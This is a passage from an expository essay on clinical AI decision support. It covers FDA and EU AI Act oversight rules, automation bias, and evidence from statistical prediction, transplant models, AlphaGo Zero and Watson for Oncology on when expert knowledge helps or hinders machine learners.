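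*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a randomised trial in real clinics in which some doctors received a chatbot's assessment of the patient. If they had copied it, their notes should have differed from those of doctors who worked without it. A program used to tell the notes apart did little better than chance, and comparisons of the diagnoses, tests and treatment plans found no significant differences. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the trial didn't insert errors into the assessments, so it can't show how many the doctors would have caught.

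### What the FDA requires

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the Food and Drug Administration issued in January, explains the four conditions. The software must:

1. not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors
2. work with medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single blood-pressure reading
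3. support a health professional's decision without directing it
4. let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Software that fails a condition generally becomes a device that the FDA oversees, but it isn't banned. To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers state the intended users and patients, list the inputs and describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. The software should also show when a patient's data are missing or unexpected.

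The FDA doesn't consider the fourth condition met if the decision is urgent, because the professional is unlikely to have time for an independent review. A program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack could therefore be exempt from device regulation, while one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours could not. A vasopressor policy that reads continuous blood pressure would fail at least the first and fourth conditions.

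The third condition has become looser in practice. At a public briefing in March on *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA officials said the agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A single answer gives clinicians no other options to compare, and it resembles the suggested ratings that misled the radiologists.

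Developers of regulated devices can get some later changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA covers in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan describes the intended modifications, how the developer will build, validate and introduce them, and what their effects may be (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the developer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one (Mondaq, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The regulator therefore reviews the method for changing the model before the changed model exists. Clinicians who have learned where the old version tends to fail may need to learn again after an update.

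Rules for generative AI, such as language models, are less settled. FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper for comment in August. The paper sorts devices by how independently they act and how serious an error would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports this approach but wants it refined (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). *GenAI*, published by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports more than 500 comments.

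### What the EU will require

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or override it, stop the system and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties correspond closely to the four premises, except that neither article sets a minimum time for review.

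The duties don't apply yet because an amendment postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists directly, such as triage of emergency patients. The later date is for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, which included many medical devices in the original Act.

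### What the rules leave untested

Both sets of rules concern what a reviewer is able to do, and neither sets a minimum for how many errors reviewers must catch. The FDA states only that developers "may need to perform usability testing" to determine whether their software meets the fourth condition. The clinicians in the Michigan trial had an explanation and enough information to diagnose most patients correctly, yet biased advice still misled them. Reviewers could be misled in the same way even if a developer supplied everything the guidance recommends.

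The rules also can't make reviewers notice when the system fails to give advice. The FDA's definition of automation bias includes failing to act because the software gave no prompt, but the experiments described here mostly test whether people follow wrong advice. If a sepsis alarm stays silent, the clinician has no recommendation to reject. To find out whether an alarm makes staff less watchful, a study would need to include sick patients the system misses and compare staff who have the alarm with staff who don't.

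A useful test would insert plausible errors into simulated or archived cases, at about the rate expected in practice, and count both the unsafe advice that reviewers accept and the safe advice that they stop. Reviewers would have a normal workload and be tested again after several months of use, once they have had time to get used to the system. This would take a lot of reviewing time. If one recommendation in 100 were unsafe, reviewers would have to work through 7,600 cases to see as many unsafe recommendations as the 38 physicians saw in 228.

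## When expert structure helps learning and when it hinders

Suppose a hospital wants to know how much a standard dose of a vasopressor raises blood pressure in patients with a rare heart condition. A specialist's estimate is off by 2 mmHg, and individual patients' responses vary around the true average with a standard deviation of 10 mmHg. The specialist's squared error is 2², or 4, regardless of the number of patients, while the average of n patients has an expected squared error of 10²/n, or 100/n. The patient average is therefore expected to be more accurate than the specialist only once the hospital has data from more than 25 patients.

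The hospital can also mix the two. If the specialist's estimate gets a weight of w and the patients' average gets 1 − w, the expected squared error is

4w² + (1 − w)² × 100/n,

which is smallest when w = 25/(n + 25).

| Patients | Specialist alone | Data alone | Best mixture | Weight on the specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 3.3 | 0.83 |
| 25 | 4 | 4 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
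| 1,000 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.098 | 0.02 |

With the best weight, the error is 100/(n + 25), where n is the number of patients the hospital has treated. The hospital would get the same error from 25 more patients and no specialist, so the specialist's opinion helps a lot when the hospital has treated five patients and very little when it has treated 1,000.

A hard constraint fixes w, the weight on the expert's estimate, at 1, so the squared error would still be 4 after a million patients. Fixing w at 0.5 gives an error of 1 + 25/n, which is lower than the error from the data alone when there are fewer than 75 patients but never falls below 1. A soft constraint that penalizes every violation behaves much like a fixed w of 0.5, because the total penalty grows as fast as the evidence against the expert.

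Only relevant patients count towards n. A hospital with 20,000 records may have just 12 patients with the rare condition, so the formula gives the specialist a weight of 0.68 for that condition. The weight would be about 0.01 for a common condition with 2,000 patients.

The formula also depends on the size of the expert's error, which nobody knows in advance. If the builder assumes 2 mmHg and the true figure is 6, the mixture's squared error at 25 patients is 10, compared with 4 for the data alone. At 1,000 patients the two errors are 0.12 and 0.10, so a mixture that shifts weight to the data as the sample grows limits the harm from a wrong assumption.

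The general case for building expert knowledge into a learner rests on four premises:

1. Experts know something true that the data don't show.
2. They can state it.
3. The encoding preserves it.
4. The learner can overrule whatever is wrong.

### Clinicians against formulas

Many studies cast doubt on how much experts know beyond what a statistical formula includes. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, and found that the formulas usually did at least as well. William Grove and Meehl counted 136 such comparisons in 1996. The formula was clearly better in 64, the two were about equal in another 64, and the clinicians were better in eight. A meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues in 2000 found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average.

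The philosophers Bishop and Trout conclude that experts should sometimes use a formula that "a smart 8-year-old could solve" to decide their cases, though they add that discovering it takes some expertise.

Dawes (1979) writes in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that experts are "much better at selecting and coding information than they are at integrating it". In one study he describes, doctors coded several features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymph system, and then rated the overall severity of each. Their overall ratings didn't predict how long patients survived, but a regression on the features they had coded did.

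Dawes then asked how much the weights in a formula matter. The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The "model of the judge" is a linear formula fitted to a person's predictions. The random weights always had the right sign, so a higher test score, for example, counted in a student's favour.

| Prediction | Judges | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
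|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, by 29 psychologists | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, by 80 students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| First-year grades, by 41 other students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by teachers, by an admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

A formula fitted to a judge's predictions was more accurate than the judge every time. It applies the judge's usual weights consistently, while people vary from case to case. But random weights did about as well as the judges' weights, or better, so the judges' sense of how much each input mattered added little. Most of their useful knowledge lay in which inputs to use and the direction of each effect.

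Some of these judges were graduate students, and the committee's figure comes from only 23 applicants. But the psychologists were trained for their task, and none beat the fitted formula.

Dawes reports that fitted weights need about 15 to 20 cases per input before they predict new cases better than equal weights do. Fitted weights did better in the psychiatric study, which had 78 patients per input, but worse in the grade predictions, which had only nine students per input. The prostate cancer study found a similar limit, since its nine constraints on direction improved performance only with samples of 100 and 200 patients.

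These results favour monotonic constraints and expert-chosen inputs over seeding with an expert's whole policy, which also copies how the expert weighs the evidence. Experts may still have an advantage when they use information that nobody recorded. Dawes claimed only that no study had found clinical judgement superior when the clinician and the formula used the same codable inputs. Grove and Meehl thought that the eight exceptions probably came from chance and from clinicians having more information than the formula.

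Meehl's example was a formula that correctly gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. But people remember the exceptions they spotted better than the ones they imagined. Dawes recommends that clinicians record their predictions to find out which kind is more common.

### Adding doctors' judgement to a transplant model

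In *Algorithm, Human, or the Centaur*, first released in 2022, Orfanoudaki, Saghafian and colleagues tested both sides of this argument on transplant patients at the Mayo Clinic in Arizona. They used gradient-boosted trees and records of 1,537 kidney, liver and heart transplants to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They also asked 38 physicians and other practitioners to estimate that risk for some of the same patients, using the same information.

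The experts' AUC was 0.55, barely above chance, while the model's was 0.89 on the same patients. Transplant specialists reached 0.65, and specialists in hormones and diabetes reached 0.51. The published percentages imply that only 24 of the 125 estimates concerned patients who did return, so the subgroup figures are rough.

The experts' judgement improved the model. Orfanoudaki and colleagues fitted a linear formula to the experts' estimates and gave the model the formula's value for each patient in the training data as an extra input. On the full test sets, the AUC rose from 0.840 to 0.864.

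The formula used only measurements that the model already had, such as age, body mass index and blood glucose, so it added no new information about a patient, only a potentially useful way to combine those measurements. A model with dozens of inputs and fewer than 1,200 training patients might need many more cases to find that combination on its own. But Dawes's results suggest that almost any sum with the right signs might have helped as much. Repeating the experiment with equal or random weights would show whether the doctors' weights mattered.

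Orfanoudaki and colleagues attribute the gain to human intuition that complements the algorithm. They point out that some experts gave a higher risk than the model did for patients who returned to hospital, which happened in 29% of the estimates for those patients. However, the experts also gave a higher risk than the model in 62% of the estimates for patients who didn't return. Anyone who guesses high will sometimes be closer to the truth, so the 29% is weak evidence of insight.

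The survey contains a better sign that experts had knowledge the data lacked. The transplant specialists were poor at estimating risk from the record, but when the researchers asked what they would change for a high-risk patient, some mentioned making sure that someone could care for the patient at home. Home support wasn't among the model's inputs, and the record should have included it.

### When experts disagree

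Even if each expert knows something useful, their statements may conflict. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) examines this among 11 intensive care consultants at one Glasgow hospital. Each consultant rated the same 60 cases from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable). Each case listed six familiar values, including blood pressure, heart rate and the doses of two drugs.

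Agreement among the 11 consultants was 0.38 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Separate models were then trained on each consultant's ratings and run on 2,600 cases from an outside database. The average agreement between two models was 0.26. A hospital that had asked a different consultant to label the training data would have got a substantially different model.

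A majority vote, the usual way to resolve disagreement between experts, worked badly here. Half of the outside cases were patients about to leave intensive care alive and half were patients about to die, and the researchers treated A and E, respectively, as the right answers. A model trained on the majority vote of all 11 consultants answered 25% of the cases correctly. The researchers then kept only the consultants whose ratings a model could reproduce well, because such ratings probably follow a consistent rule. A model trained on these consultants' majority vote answered 44% correctly.

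Sylolypavan and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that builders should check each expert's consistency before looking for a consensus. A model that answered A for every patient would have scored 0.50, better than either vote. The test also counts every B, C or D as wrong, which favours consultants who use the ends of the scale. When the researchers averaged each patient's predictions over five hours and used a more lenient cut-off, the selected vote was only slightly better than the full one.

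Consistent experts can also disagree with each other. One of the most consistent consultants rated 10% of the cases E and 3% C, while another rated 2% E and 37% C. The agreement between their models was only 0.27. The two consultants apparently followed clear but different rules.

Disagreement among experts is a serious objection to treating one expert's ratings as the truth, but it matters less for narrower questions. Consultants who can't agree whether a patient should be rated B or C may still agree that a higher dose of noradrenaline is a worse sign than a lower one, other things being equal. The survey behind the prostate cancer constraints relied on this kind of agreement about the direction of an effect. Where experts disagree about the direction, the builder has good reason to let the model learn the effect from the data without a constraint.

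Agreement between experts can also be misleading. In the transplant study, their agreement (kappa) rose from 0.13 to 0.35 after they saw the model's prediction, because they had all moved towards the same advice rather than independently discovering the truth.

### What AlphaGo Zero did without

The best-known evidence that expert knowledge can hold a learner back comes from the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict human players' moves and then improved by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and learned only from self-play.

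In each position, the program used its neural network to look ahead through possible continuations. This search usually found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. The program then trained the network to choose moves more like those the search had found and to predict the winner of each game. The improved network made the next search stronger.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. A larger network trained for 40 days reached a higher rating than any earlier version. The ratings below use the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means about a 75% chance of winning.

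| Program | Knowledge from human play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, 2015 | Human games and hand-designed inputs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, 2016 | Human games and hand-designed inputs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, 2017 | Human games at the start, and hand-designed inputs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | None | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win is weak evidence about the effect of training on human games alone, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. In a separate test, Silver and colleagues found that each of two changes to the network's design raised playing strength by about 600 Elo points.

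AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison. It used the same type of network and the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games. AlphaGo Zero won their match 89–11, which shows that a program can do without human games. But Master also had hand-designed inputs and used fast simulated games to judge positions, so the result doesn't show how much the human games hurt Master.

The researchers also trained a network of the same design only to predict human moves. It predicted them better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training. This is a problem for the premise that encoding preserves what experts know. A record of moves preserves what people did, including their mistakes, but not why, so a network can copy experts more faithfully and still play worse.

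However, that comparison didn't test seeding, because the network that learned from human games never trained by playing against itself. A direct test would start two otherwise identical programs, one from human games and one from random moves, and give both the same amount of self-play.

Nor did AlphaGo Zero start with nothing. Silver and colleagues list the knowledge it had:

- the exact rules, including which moves are legal and how each one changes the board
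- a scoring system that can settle any finished game
- the fact that the board is a grid, which determined the shape of the network's input
- the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value.

All of this is true without exception, and a program can encode it exactly. The knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did without was mostly advice about good play. For example, earlier programs never considered certain moves that usually weaken a player's own group of stones, but AlphaGo Zero could try them.

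Leaving out advice also delayed some learning. One of the first things human beginners learn is the ladder, a sequence of captures that can run across the board. AlphaGo Zero understood ladders only much later in its training. A teacher could have explained them in a minute, but the delay hardly mattered because the program could play millions of games.

### The Bitter Lesson

Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, say the program was stronger because it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, extends this claim to 70 years of AI research, arguing that general methods that make use of more computation are eventually the most effective by a large margin.

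Sutton also explains why researchers keep building in knowledge anyway. The computing power available during a typical project is roughly fixed, so expert knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. Over a slightly longer period, though, computing becomes much cheaper. As in the calculation with the specialist and the patients, built-in knowledge brings a fixed error, while the error of a general method keeps falling.

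A week later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton in *A Better Lesson* (2019), disputing the idea that more computation and less built-in knowledge always win. According to *The Wrong Classroom* (2019), a response to both essays, Brooks's main point is that people had to choose the designs that made search and learning succeed in Sutton's examples, so these were never cases of pure search and learning.

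AlphaGo Zero supports both Sutton and Brooks. Its designers matched the network's structure to the board's grid and used the game's symmetries, as Brooks would expect. But they gave it no information about which openings were good, and it learned to favor corner sequences that professionals hadn't known. Sutton's argument is stronger against advice on how to act than against exact facts about the problem.

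It is also an argument about the long run, and a hospital that needs a model this year can't wait for the next decade's computing power. When computing is limited, expert knowledge can still produce better results. RHEA, for example, outperformed evolution from scratch over the same number of generations.

### From Go to the hospital

More computing power gave AlphaGo Zero more experience, because a computer can play as many games as its owner can pay for. Pedro Domingos, author of *The Master Algorithm*, told Axios (*New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans*, 2017) that the number of games was an advance in itself. A hospital can't get more patients by adding computing power. The AI Clinician learned from 17,083 admissions, about 0.35% of the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in its first three days.

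AlphaGo Zero also had better experience to learn from than a sepsis policy does. It had the exact rules for how each move changes the board and who wins the game, and it could try any move and observe the result. A sepsis policy can learn only from records of what clinicians chose to do.

Checking for progress was easy too. A new version of AlphaGo Zero had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the best version so far before it could produce training games. In medicine, each comparable check would require a small clinical trial.

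Go is therefore weak evidence that medicine can do without experts. Insulin dosing is more like Go than sepsis is, because it has a usable simulator and quick feedback, so self-taught policies have a better chance there. If someone built a sufficiently accurate simulator of sepsis, Sutton's argument would apply to sepsis too. But physiologists would probably have to supply much of the simulator's content, so expert knowledge would move from the policy to the model of the patient.

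A program that only imitates experts cannot detect their mistakes, and this result from Go does carry over to medicine. Self-play provided evidence of those mistakes in Go, but in medicine that evidence has to come from patients' outcomes.

### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, shows what can happen without that evidence. IBM developed it with physicians at one hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, and hospitals in several countries bought it. In 2018 the news site STAT reported, from internal IBM documents, that the physicians had trained it largely on invented patients and the treatments they would choose for them. According to the documents, specialists had found "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. In one test case, the system suggested a drug that can cause serious bleeding for a patient who was already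 bleeding severely.

The recommendations also fitted some places better than others. In 2019 Na Zhou and colleagues compared them with the treatments doctors in a Chinese hospital had chosen for 362 patients. The recommendations matched the doctors' choices for 96% of patients with ovarian cancer but only 12% of those with stomach cancer. Zhou's team attributed the mismatches mainly to differences in the disease and in the drugs available.

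The system could have been right despite the low agreement, since the New York physicians may have known something the Chinese doctors didn't. But training a system on physicians' preferences can't show which group was right. If the system had also learned from Chinese patients' outcomes, those outcomes could at least have changed its recommendations.

The expert knowledge used to train Watson for Oncology may have been sound for the patients those experts usually treated, although the system is often cited as a failure of expert knowledge. That knowledge came from one group of experts, and the training contained no outcomes that could correct it. AlphaGo Zero was at the other extreme, with no expert advice and nearly unlimited feedback.

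### When the records mislead

Overruling the expert on the basis of data can do harm. The calculation at the start assumed that the patients' average would approach the truth as more patients were added. Suppose instead that the average is off by 3 mmHg because clinicians gave the drug mainly to patients who were already recovering. Its expected squared error is then 9 + 100/n, so the specialist, with a squared error of 4, is more accurate at every sample size.

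As patients accumulate, the weight of 25/(n + 25) now moves the estimate away from the specialist's nearly correct value and towards the records, and the squared error approaches 9.

Two of the four premises therefore conflict where experts are most needed. When something is missing from the data because there are too few cases, more cases will show it, and the learned result can safely override the expert's judgment. But more of the same data won't help if the gap comes from how the data arose, as with the asthma rule in the pneumonia records.

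A builder can avoid the conflict by using different data to overrule different kinds of expert advice. Records from the same hospital can correct an expert's guess about a dose, but they can't overrule a warning that those records are misleading. Overruling that warning requires patients from elsewhere, a trial or direct evidence about how the data came about. For example, dropping the most disputed of the intensive care rules that clinicians had scored lowered the AUC on similar patients but raised it on later ones.

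### Experiments with good and bad advice

Few experiments have varied the quality of expert advice while keeping everything else the same. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did so in simulated control tasks. Each learner received demonstrations from several demonstrators but no information about how good each one was. In one setting, the demonstrators' rates of optimal actions ranged from 10% to 90%. In another, every demonstrator was poor, with rates between 5% and 15%.

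The method uses differences between demonstrators to identify who is reliable. Suppose clinician A makes a good decision 80% of the time and clinician B 20% of the time, and each contributes 1,000 decisions. The records then hold 1,000 good decisions, of which A made 800, and 1,000 poor ones, of which B made 800. A program that learns to predict who made each decision will find that one kind of decision is typical of A and another of B.

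The program can't determine which kind of decision is good, because the data would look the same if clinician B were the better one. Pan and colleagues therefore ask an expert to judge at least one decision, which is enough to label all the others. The program then practises in the simulator, with a higher reward for actions that resemble the good decisions, and updates its scoring as it meets new situations.

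In both settings, the method outperformed the alternatives and came close to methods that had received only the optimal demonstrations. Poor advice can be useful if the learner can tell it from good advice, but this works only if the demonstrators differ. If A and B both made good decisions half the time, the program couldn't use their records to tell which decisions were good. A mistaken habit shared by every clinician in a hospital would be just as hard to detect. The method also needs a simulator to practise in.

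Learners that cannot tell good advice from bad depend more on the quality of the advice they receive. Towell and Shavlik found this when they reversed some of the conditions in their rules, as did Zeng and colleagues when they gave their critic less knowledge of the task.

None of these experiments trained a treatment policy on advice from clinicians of different ability. A study could ask specialists and junior doctors to state directions, thresholds and complete protocols, then train the same learner on each set of advice with different amounts of data. This would show which kinds of knowledge depend most on the expert's skill. Dawes's results suggest that juniors would do nearly as well as specialists at stating directions but worse at choosing which inputs to include.

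### Conditions that predict help or harm

| What to check | Expert structure is likely to help | Expert structure is likely to hinder |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant cases | Fewer than about 15 to 20 for each input | Thousands, including the unusual patients |
| Type of knowledge | Inputs, directions and exact rules | Precise weights, or a whole policy to copy |
| Agreement | Experts from several places agree when asked separately | Experts disagree, or all come from one hospital |
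| How the data arose | Past treatment hides an effect that experts understand | Trials or a good simulator show what each action does |
| Cost of a mistake during learning | A patient could die | The learner loses a game |
| Later correction | New outcomes can change the encoded knowledge | The encoding is fixed and nobody reviews it |

A builder can test whether an expert's knowledge improves a model's accuracy by training the model with and without it on samples of increasing size. If the advantage disappears once the sample reaches 200 patients and the hospital has 20,000, the knowledge isn't needed for overall accuracy. It may still help with rare patients, so the builder should repeat the comparison for each important subgroup. The results are trustworthy only if the test records don't share the training data's faults.

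The conditions can conflict. A limit on the dose of a dangerous drug may slightly lower average performance in a hospital with plenty of data and still be worth keeping, because it prevents rare but fatal errors. The builder should measure how much the limit lowers performance and let clinicians decide whether the protection is worth it. Once enough reliable outcomes are available, an expert's guess about the ideal dose has no such justification, and the learner should be free to replace it.
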